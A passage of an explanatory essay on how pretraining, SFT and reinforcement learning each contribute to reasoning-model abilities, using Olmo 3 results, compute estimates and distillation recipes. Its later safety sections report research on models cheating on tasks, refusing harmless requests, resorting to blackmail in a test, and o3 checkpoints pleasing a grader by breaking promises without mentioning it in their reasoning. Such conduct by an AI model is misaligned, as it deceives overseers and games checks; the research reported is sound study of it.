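| single best moves, with other data | 31% | 53% | 41% |
| the same mixture, longer training | 29% | 48% | 60% |
| sequences of best moves, with other data, longer training | 28% | 48% | 57% |

The four checkpoints looked almost equal on this task before RL and ended up to 26 points apart. The two longer runs had twice as many RL problems, which explains part of their lead. The share of legal moves distinguished the weakest checkpoint from the others. The reasoning rating is unreliable by itself, because the original Qwen model was rated higher than any fine-tuned checkpoint even though only 12% of the moves it mentioned were legal. These predictors are promising, but they were tested on about a dozen runs from one base model and are unproven elsewhere.

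The SFT examples also affected whether a model's written reasoning still matched its answer after RL. Models trained on sequences of moves mostly kept choosing moves that followed from their reasoning. The model trained only on single best moves played about as well, but its reasoning rating fell from 5.0 to 2.2 out of 10 during RL. In one case it discussed moving the king to f2 and activating the rooks, then played b2 to b3, which it had never mentioned. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that SFT had taught it to recognise good moves but not to explain them, and RL rewarded only the move.

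## How large is each stage's share in published training recipes?

Few developers publish scores after every stage of training a full-size reasoning model. The Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3, so we can see how much the model improved at each stage. However, because of several features of the recipe, these gains don't measure how much each stage contributed to the model's final ability.

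### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The table follows the two sizes of Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, on MATH and the harder AIME 2025.

| After this stage | MATH, 7B | MATH, 32B | AIME 2025, 7B | AIME 2025, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 12.2% | 26.7% | – | – |
| Mid-training | 41.4% | 46.9% | – | – |
| Extension to longer texts | 39.8% | 42.9% | – | – |
| SFT | 94.4% | 95.6% | 57.6% | 66.2% |
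| Preference tuning | 92.4% | 95.9% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| RL | 95.1% | 96.1% | 64.6% | 72.5% |
| Longer RL (Olmo 3.1) | – | 96.2% | – | 78.1% |

SFT produced by far the largest jump, though part of it may come from a change in tests. Ettinger and colleagues tested the base models on one suite and the later models, which could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, on another.

They did not list AIME scores for the base models, but Noukhovitch's breakdown of AIME 2025 results by difficulty gives an upper limit for one of them. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 22.7% on the easiest group of problems, 3.8% on an equally large middle group and zero on the rest, so its overall score was below 13%. SFT then added at least 44 points, preference tuning 5 and RL 2, so RL accounts for less than 4% of the total gain.

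On other skills the order is reversed. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions of kinds that were absent from its training. The 32-billion-weight model scored 37.0% after SFT, 34.4% after preference tuning and 68.1% after the longer RL run. RL therefore contributed 108% of the improvement since SFT, because it also made up for the drop during preference tuning. This suggests that "share" is the wrong word for these numbers. On AlpacaEval, preference tuning raised the score from 69.1% to 78.6%, and RL lowered it back to 69.1%.

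The Allen Institute also ran RL directly on the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model, without SFT or preference tuning. Trained on about 13,300 mathematics problems, the model improved sharply on AIME in the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that. Its results came close to those of DAPO, an earlier RL recipe that started from the much larger Qwen2.5-32B and ran for roughly ten times as many steps. Random rewards did not improve Olmo 3, but they do improve Qwen2.5-Math, which makes that model's RL gains hard to interpret.

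Pass@32 also rose in the RL-only branch. Ettinger and colleagues take this as evidence that RL pushed the model beyond its initial capabilities, but sharpening alone can raise pass@32.

The branch also doesn't show what RL can do without imitation, because the base model had already seen reasoning traces in mid-training. In a comparison of two early versions, the one with too little reasoning data never learned to write longer answers during RL, and it did not backtrack or check its work. Adding traces and instructions to mid-training raised the base model's average mathematics score from 43.1% to 48.7% without changing the total number of tokens. In a table of stages, that improvement counts toward mid-training, although other developers save this kind of material for SFT.

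### Why the last stage's gain is not its share

A stage's gain depends on what came before it. For the 7-billion-weight model, Ettinger and colleagues tested preference tuning and RL separately and together.

| Training after SFT | AIME 2025 | IFEval (following instructions) | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.6% | 77.9% | 70.1% |
| preference tuning | 62.7% | 75.9% | 72.7% |
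| RL | 62.4% | 82.8% | 71.9% |
| preference tuning, then RL | 64.2% | 82.3% | 74.1% |

On AIME 2025, RL added 4.8 points to the SFT model but only 1.5 to the model that had also had preference tuning. Preference tuning likewise looks worth 5.1 points if RL is absent and 1.8 if RL follows. The two gains add up to 9.9 points when measured separately, yet the two stages together improved the score by 6.6. Much of what they teach evidently overlaps, and whichever comes first gets the credit. (Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or so may be noise.)

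The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint gain in game theory, averages each contributor's gain over every order in which the contributors could be added. Here it assigns 3.15 points to RL and 3.45 to preference tuning. This convention is reasonable for two stages that each work without the other, but it is much less useful for pretraining, because the later stages would achieve nothing without it.

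The effect of training data also depends on the training objective, so results can't be credited to the data alone. Olmo 3's preference tuning used pairs of responses, the better one from Qwen3-32B and the worse one from Qwen3-0.6B, and trained the model to make the better response more likely relative to the worse. Training an SFT version of the model on the pairs raised its average score from 70.3% to 72.9%, but fine-tuning it on the better responses alone lowered the score to 64.5%. The researchers suspect that the better responses were weaker than those the model had already learned from, so copying them did harm, while the contrast with a much worse model's responses still provided a useful signal.

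Later stages also have less room to improve a score that is already high. After SFT, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 95.6% on MATH, so later stages could add at most 4.4 points. On AIME 2025, its failure rate fell from 29.3% before RL to 21.9% afterwards. RL looks considerably more important if this change is described as removing a quarter of the remaining failures rather than as a gain of 7.4 points.

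RL's measured contribution also depends on when the developers stop training. The first release of the 32-billion-parameter model had 750 steps of RL, which added 1.8 points on AIME 2025. The Allen Institute then continued the run to 2,300 steps and gained another 5.6 points, bringing the total to about four times the gain at first release. It stopped because it ran out of compute, before performance had fully levelled off.

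How well the developers carry out RL matters too. The MiniCPM RL Team trained a model with 2 billion weights both with and without a critic, a network that estimates how well a partial solution is going. Both runs used the same data and the same amount of computing. The version with a critic kept improving and reached 81% on AIME 2025 by step 334, while the version without one peaked at 74% after about 154 steps and then drifted. Both runs started from the same model, so the 7-point difference reflects the quality of the RL and doesn't measure how much ability remained to be found after the supervised stages.

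### How much computing goes into reinforcement learning

Ettinger and colleagues report how many chips and days most training stages of the 32-billion-parameter model took, so readers can estimate RL's share of the total compute.

| Stage | GPU-days (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 40,700 | 80% |
| Mid-training and extension to longer texts | 2,600 | 5% |
| SFT, including trials of four learning rates | 1,500 | 3% |
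| RL for the first release | 1,100 | 2% |
| Continued RL for Olmo 3.1 | 4,700 | 9% |

RL's estimated share of the total rose from about 2% at the first release to about 12% for Olmo 3.1. The estimate assumes that the first RL run used 224 GPUs, as listed in the developers' description of their setup. It leaves out preference tuning, which would add little, and any abandoned RL runs.

These are shares of chip time, and RL uses much less of each chip's capacity than pretraining does. In pretraining, Olmo 3 used about 41% of its chips' theoretical capacity for arithmetic. In a small benchmark of the Allen Institute's RL software, the chips generating attempts used about 1% of theirs, and the chips updating the model spent three quarters of their time waiting for attempts. RL's share of arithmetic operations would therefore be much smaller than 12%. This makes Olmo 3 hard to compare with the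 chess experiments, which measured shares in operations and found that the best share for RL ranged from 5% to 32% for the smallest model.

Neither count measures RL's contribution to ability. The continued run took about three times as many GPU-days as all of mid-training. It raised AIME 2025 by 5.6 points and IFBench by 20.5, but lowered AlpacaEval by 5.1. Mid-training raised the model's MATH score by 20.2 points. The Allen Institute could not simply have done more of the training that used less compute, because each stage trained a different model, and further SFT on the responses it had was starting to make the model worse.

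### Specialists that train the next model

Olmo 3 is also an unusually simple case. Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who both worked on it, discuss newer recipes in *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, an episode of Lambert's Interconnects podcast. Lambert says Olmo 3 added reasoning to an existing three-stage recipe, which produced a strong model but does not represent what the leading companies do.

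In many of the 2026 recipes, developers train several specialist models, for instance in mathematics, programming and tool use. Each specialist goes through SFT and then RL in its own field. The developers then transfer the specialists' skills into one general model.

| Model | Specialists trained with RL | How their abilities reach the final model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 6 | SFT on the specialists' outputs, then one RL run on mixed tasks |
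| MiMo Flash V2 (January 2026) | about 6 | on-policy distillation |
| DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026) | more than 10 | on-policy distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | more than 10 | two rounds of on-policy distillation, with updated specialists in the second |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) | 3 | SFT on the specialists' reasoning traces, then a final RL run |

In on-policy distillation, the specialist for each field is the general model's teacher. Not every developer works this way. GLM-5 went through RL for reasoning, then agentic tasks, then general tasks. The published recipe for Kimi K2.5 describes one joint RL stage for text and images and does not mention multiple teachers.

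Interconnects gives three reasons for the change. Mixing mathematics, programming and agent tasks in a single RL run eventually improves one ability at the expense of another. Separate teams can build specialists in parallel, which lets a large company use more people. And on-policy distillation has become reliable enough to combine the results. Lambert doubts that such a recipe is worthwhile for models the size of Olmo 3, so it may not replace the simpler one everywhere.

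Credit is much harder to divide when a general model learns from specialists. Suppose RL raises a programming specialist's score on some test from 30% to 70%. A general model, also at 30%, then trains on the specialist's trajectories and reaches 68%. In the general model's own training, imitation adds 38 points and RL adds none. But without the specialist's RL, the trajectories would have come from a model that scored 30%, and copying them would have achieved almost nothing. Skipping the imitation stage would also lose the 38 points, so in a sense both stages are responsible for the whole gain.

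The source of the gains is even harder to identify when developers use the trajectories in earlier stages. If they add the specialist's trajectories to the next model's mid-training data, that model may start RL at 60%. Someone who compares it with its predecessor will conclude that RL contributed less because the base model was better, although an earlier RL run produced that improvement.

Olmo 3's SFT data consist largely of reasoning written by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and by DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek had used RL extensively to train R1. The 44 points that SFT added on AIME 2025 therefore include the results of DeepSeek's RL. Timbers suspects that Chinese developers distill from both their own specialist models and the leading closed models.

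The specialists' successes also depended on supervised training. Each specialist began with SFT, often on trajectories from an older model that had itself been through RL, and every model in the chain was first trained on human text. Over several generations, RL finds solutions, other models learn them by imitation with little compute, and the next round of RL starts from a model that can solve somewhat harder problems. A table of the latest model's training stages starts at an arbitrary point in this process.

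### Is the progress in the data?

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in computing and "algorithmic progress", meaning everything that growth in computing does not explain. According to an alternative account from August 2025, much of this remainder is really progress in data. Qwen3 has almost the same design as the much older Llama 2, but it is far better at mathematics and code, and its training data contain far more of both. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that produce training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, much of it apparently from leading AI developers. The account is based on experience in the field rather than a controlled test, though a partial test followed in 2026.

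In that test, researchers trained small models using different combinations of model designs and training methods from 2019 to 2025 and public text collections from the same period. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the computing needed to reach the same score by a factor of about 12, while replacing the 2019 design and training methods with those of 2025 cut it by a factor of 3.7.

If the two savings were independent, they would multiply to a factor of 44. The measured improvement from changing both was about 1.57-fold per year, or a factor of 15 over six years. The better design therefore saves only another 1.25-fold after the better text, while the better text saves another fourfold after the better design. The better text saves more in either order, but how much more depends on which change one counts first. Preference tuning and RL in Olmo 3 present the same difficulty.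 The estimates here are also noisy, and some rely on extrapolation.

The experiment is weak evidence about reasoning models. Its largest runs used $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, about a hundred-thousandth of what it took to pretrain the larger Olmo 3. It measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Better designs may also matter more at large scale, where they keep long training runs from failing. Most importantly, the experiment covered only pretraining on ordinary text, with no synthetic reasoning data and no RL.

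Even if better data explained all the progress, that would not show how much came from imitation and how much from RL. RL also needs problems, answer keys and simulated software for agents to practise on, all of which the 2025 account counts as data. It also lists the switch to RLVR among the few algorithmic changes with a massive impact, and adds that RLVR began to work partly because better data had produced starting models that sometimes succeeded. Once developers train a new model on trajectories that RL has produced, gains that came from an algorithm in the earlier model count as gains from data in the new one.

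In June 2026 Hugh Zhang reported that GPT-2 reached 24% on GSM8K after SFT on solutions from newer models, followed by RL. This is far more than one would expect, since Gan and Isola's experiments found essentially no helpful changes close to GPT-2's original weights. But the score also reflects the years of work, including RL, that went into making the newer models. It doesn't show that GPT-2's own pretraining contained the ability, or that RL alone could have produced it.

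### What new mathematics can show

During 2026, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics. Nobody had written down solutions for them to copy, so this is strong evidence that these systems can do more than repeat reasoning that people have already published.

A new proof does not show which training stage was responsible. A system that proves a new theorem may combine a model with many attempts, other copies of the model that criticise its work, proof-checking software, and sometimes mathematicians who suggest a direction. A model that learned every step in pretraining might still produce a new proof if the system around it searches long enough. It is also possible that RL made the model likely to produce chains of reasoning that no feasible search would otherwise have reached.

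To tell these possibilities apart, a developer would have to give the model from before RL the same problem, tools and compute, and preferably do the same with the versions from before SFT and mid-training. If the earlier version also found a proof, but more slowly, RL would have made the search more efficient. If it failed even with far more compute, that would be evidence of discovery in the sense used here. The leading companies do not publish such comparisons. Outsiders have every checkpoint only for models, such as Olmo 3, that are much weaker than the ones that produce new mathematics.

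## What difference does it make which stage an ability comes from?

Which training stage an ability came from matters for predicting how fast models will improve in fields where they are still weak, but matters less to someone who only wants to use a finished model. It may also matter for safety, because some researchers expect a model trained mostly by imitation to behave better than one trained by reinforcement learning (RL).

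### What would limit further progress

If models get their abilities mainly by imitating trajectories, they can improve in a new field only as fast as people or other models produce good trajectories for it. If RL discovers solutions, their progress depends on computing power and the supply of tasks that software can check.

The author who credited most progress to better data in August 2025 made a cautious forecast on that basis. AI companies were paying doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and building copies of popular websites for agents to practise on. The author compared this to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which were programs built from rules that specialists spelled out by hand. If models need so much prepared material, the author argued, they still lack the core ability to learn that human-level AI would require. The author thought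 that covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive, and was unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

In mathematics and programming, specialist models trained with RL can now supply trajectories for the next general model, which avoids part of this problem. People still have to provide problems and checks, but writing a check for a mathematics problem takes much less work than writing out every step of the solution. Developers can also combine the two sources, for instance by having a person correct a model until it solves a problem, then training the model on the transcript with the corrections removed. The forecast remains more plausible for fields where results take months to arrive or conditions keep changing, because RL has few graded attempts to learn from there too.

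In the October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord bases a forecast on how little information each RL reward carries. A model that learns by imitation should improve more slowly near the top of the human range, much as a country's growth slows once it has no richer countries to copy. RL has no such limit, but Ord expects it to teach little outside the tasks it covers. Pretraining gave models practice in thousands of subjects their developers didn't have in mind, so the public kept finding abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that OpenAI had not known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises as developers rely more on RL, and thinks a better benchmark score will be a weaker guide to a model's other abilities.

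Longer tasks should worsen the shortage of information. Ord guesses that a software task that takes a person 1.5 hours needs a million output tokens. If token use grows in proportion to task length, a project of 170 working hours would take more than 100 million tokens and still end in a single pass-or-fail result. Scoring partial success would help, though Ord doubts that such a score would give a model more than a few useful bits of information.

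Some later developments fit this forecast. In 2026, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics, a subject on which developers concentrate their RL. The move to separate specialists also fits, because it was partly a response to trade-offs between subjects. IBM's results fit less well, because Granite improved at science during RL that included no science problems. But it may have drawn on what it learned in mid-training. The prediction of fewer surprises is hard to check. Companies seldom list the tasks they train on, so outsiders can't tell an unexpected ability from a trained one.

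Under either forecast, it remains unclear whether an automatic check would be enough in a field far from anything people have written about. Mathematics and programming have both reliable checks and a great deal of human work to imitate. AlphaZero went well beyond centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go after at most a few days of training, but no language model has clearly done the same for a whole field. An AI system did produce a result on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians who knew the area could follow it using familiar concepts. Defenders of the imitation thesis take this as a sign that models still work within human ideas, but most new results by human mathematicians also rearrange familiar concepts around one small new idea, so this doesn't distinguish the models from people.

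### Would a model built by imitation behave like a person?

The safety argument for imitation is that RL strengthens whatever raises the score, including cheating, so abilities built by RL may come with a ruthless pursuit of high scores. Imitation reproduces the range of human behaviour, which has serious faults but is seldom so single-minded. On this view, current models behave tolerably well because most of their abilities come from imitation, and each further round of RL weakens that influence.

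Proponents cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in 2023 but in a recognisably human way. They believe it had only supervised training. Others think its training included some RL, and Microsoft hasn't published the full details, so the example is weak evidence.

Critics reply that a small change can redirect a model's goals. A navigation system may store maps of a whole continent, but changing its destination takes one line of text. Similarly, RL could supply a tiny share of the information in a model and still determine what the model uses the rest for. The pretraining text also includes the writings of cruel people and stories about minds invented to be alien. RL could combine and exaggerate such patterns into behaviour unlike any real person's.

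Experiments support the point about small changes. Earlier work found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same kind of effect in other settings, including RL on reasoning models. The original result came from imitation, which is evidence that imitation isn't inherently safe. When researchers used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, the trained model did better than a comparable baseline on most of more than 50 separate benchmarks, so RL isn't always harmful either. The content of the examples and rewards may therefore matter more than the choice of method.

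Proponents of the argument accept part of the criticism. They say that if a comparatively small amount of RL has already caused visible problems, models trained with much more RL will probably behave worse.

### What readable reasoning reveals

Proponents also treat readable reasoning as evidence that RL has changed models little. Some researchers instead expect reasoning to stay readable because models get their abilities mostly from imitation. Each inference may be sound on its own, but using them to support each other would be circular.

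A model's written reasoning can be readable and still leave out steps, use words in new senses or have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Language models do much of their computation in internal numbers and turn only the results into text. Defenders of the imitation thesis answer that they claim only that RL can't have *completely* transformed a model that still writes readable text. Their comparison is a teenager who spends years becoming a research mathematician and whose later notes would baffle their younger self. This is a reasonable point about how much a model has changed, but a model could acquire a different goal with far less change.

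The readability of a model's reasoning may also depend on how much compute each stage uses. Most language models are transformers, which pretrain efficiently because they can process all the tokens of an existing text at once. However, they have to write out long chains of reasoning as text. RL benefits less from this design because it has to generate its attempts token by token anyway. If RL takes up most of the compute, developers will have less reason to avoid designs that carry out long reasoning internally rather than in text, even if RL accounts for only a small part of what models can do.

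### Gemini before and after reinforcement learning

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, from June 2026, tests directly which stages shape a model's behaviour. The researchers took the versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had been through pretraining only, and fine-tuned them on Gemini's usual SFT data. They then compared these models with the released versions, which had also been through the later stages, including RL. The tests covered:

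- how often the model made the wrong choice in a moral dilemma, and whether it recognised that it was in a test
- how often it refused harmless requests that looked harmful, or complied with harmful ones
- how often it cheated when asked to make a program run faster
- how it responded to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users

The SFT-only and released models scored about the same throughout. Google DeepMind had not expected this and concludes that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour. The team doesn't extend the claim to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. It also warns that many of the behaviours its automatic graders flagged in the user data were probably false alarms.

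Readers of the Google DeepMind post raised two objections. The experiment has no results for the models before SFT, so it can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. And RL may have changed little only because Google's safety training at that stage was weak, and a company with better methods might see a larger effect. Also, if a model that had been through RL wrote some of the SFT data, the habits a new model learns from that data may come from the first model's RL.

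### Why removing bad examples often fails

If SFT causes a bad habit, removing the examples that show it seems an obvious remedy. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that this often works surprisingly badly, and investigates three of Gemini's habits:

- expressing distress when a user repeatedly says its answers are wrong
- doubting that the year is really 2026
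- resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario

The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, using answers from either Gemini 3.1 Pro or the original Olmo data. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini's answers but not with Olmo's. When Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 supplied the answers, the fine-tuned model's scores also tended to follow those of the model that wrote them. Distress depended much less on who wrote the answers and fell when the prompts changed.

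The team then looked for the examples responsible. For date confusion, it picked out the 734 prompts where either set of answers mentioned a date. For blackmail, it picked out the 540 where either set involved roleplay.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Did the student have the habit? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | yes |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | no |
| removed | Gemini's answers | yes |

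Replacing the answers removed the habit, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Without an example of better behaviour, the student apparently learned the habit from the teacher's other answers. Those answers may contain milder versions of the habit that a filter misses, or the student may infer the habit from the general character they suggest. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

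A third explanation, subliminal learning, is unlikely to account for the habits that passed between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's traits from data with no visible connection to them. Anthropic found that this did not happen when the student and teacher started from different base models, as these two Gemini models did.

These findings concern dispositions, meaning which of the available behaviours a model tends to choose. The tests don't measure whether the SFT-only models could solve the same mathematics or programming problems as the released ones. RL could make a model much better at mathematics without changing how often it refuses or cheats. But skills and dispositions aren't fully independent. Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so its good score on that test may reflect a lack of ability rather than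 better values.

### Which traits reinforcement learning amplifies

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that one disposition of OpenAI's o3 did change during RL. They examined checkpoints from an RL run meant to improve o3's abilities, without any safety training, to find out whether the model was trying to do what its developers intended or whatever it believed the grader would reward.

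Doing what the grader rewards and doing what OpenAI's leadership prefers usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers created a conflict between them. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents saying the opposite. They then gave both copies a programming task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

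| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader therefore shifted the late checkpoint's behaviour by 78 points and the early one's by 16. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 programming tests, though unevenly. In a separate set of tests, the o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please them in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they acted to please a grader without mentioning it in their readable reasoning.

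This result doesn't contradict the Gemini comparison. The o3 run left out safety training, while the Gemini comparison used finished products. Also, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves like one that tries to satisfy its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Similar scores before and after RL therefore can't rule out a change in the model's goals. But the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 before and after RL and did not find the effect.

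Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how RL can amplify a trait that nobody rewards. Let $s$ measure how strongly a response shows the trait, and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, $T$, then changes by

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. Suppose 20% of responses flatter the user, and an update makes those responses 10% more likely on average because they happen to be correct more often. The share of flattering responses rises to 22%, although the reward depends only on correctness. Selection can't increase a trait that no response shows, so the starting model limits which dispositions RL can amplify, much as it limits which solutions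 RL can reinforce.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer. The equation closely matched the change in how often wrong suggestions swayed the model. Since the equation is true by definition for a trait of this kind, the match mainly shows that researchers can estimate the equation's terms from a limited number of samples. Calculating them also requires the probabilities after the update, so researchers can't use the equation to predict a change before training.

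In December 2026, Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures each training pressure separately. This should let developers act on the cause of a bad trait rather than its symptoms. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* is part of a research programme that tries to intervene earlier, by studying the dispositions a model gets from pretraining, mid-training and SFT before heavy RL begins.
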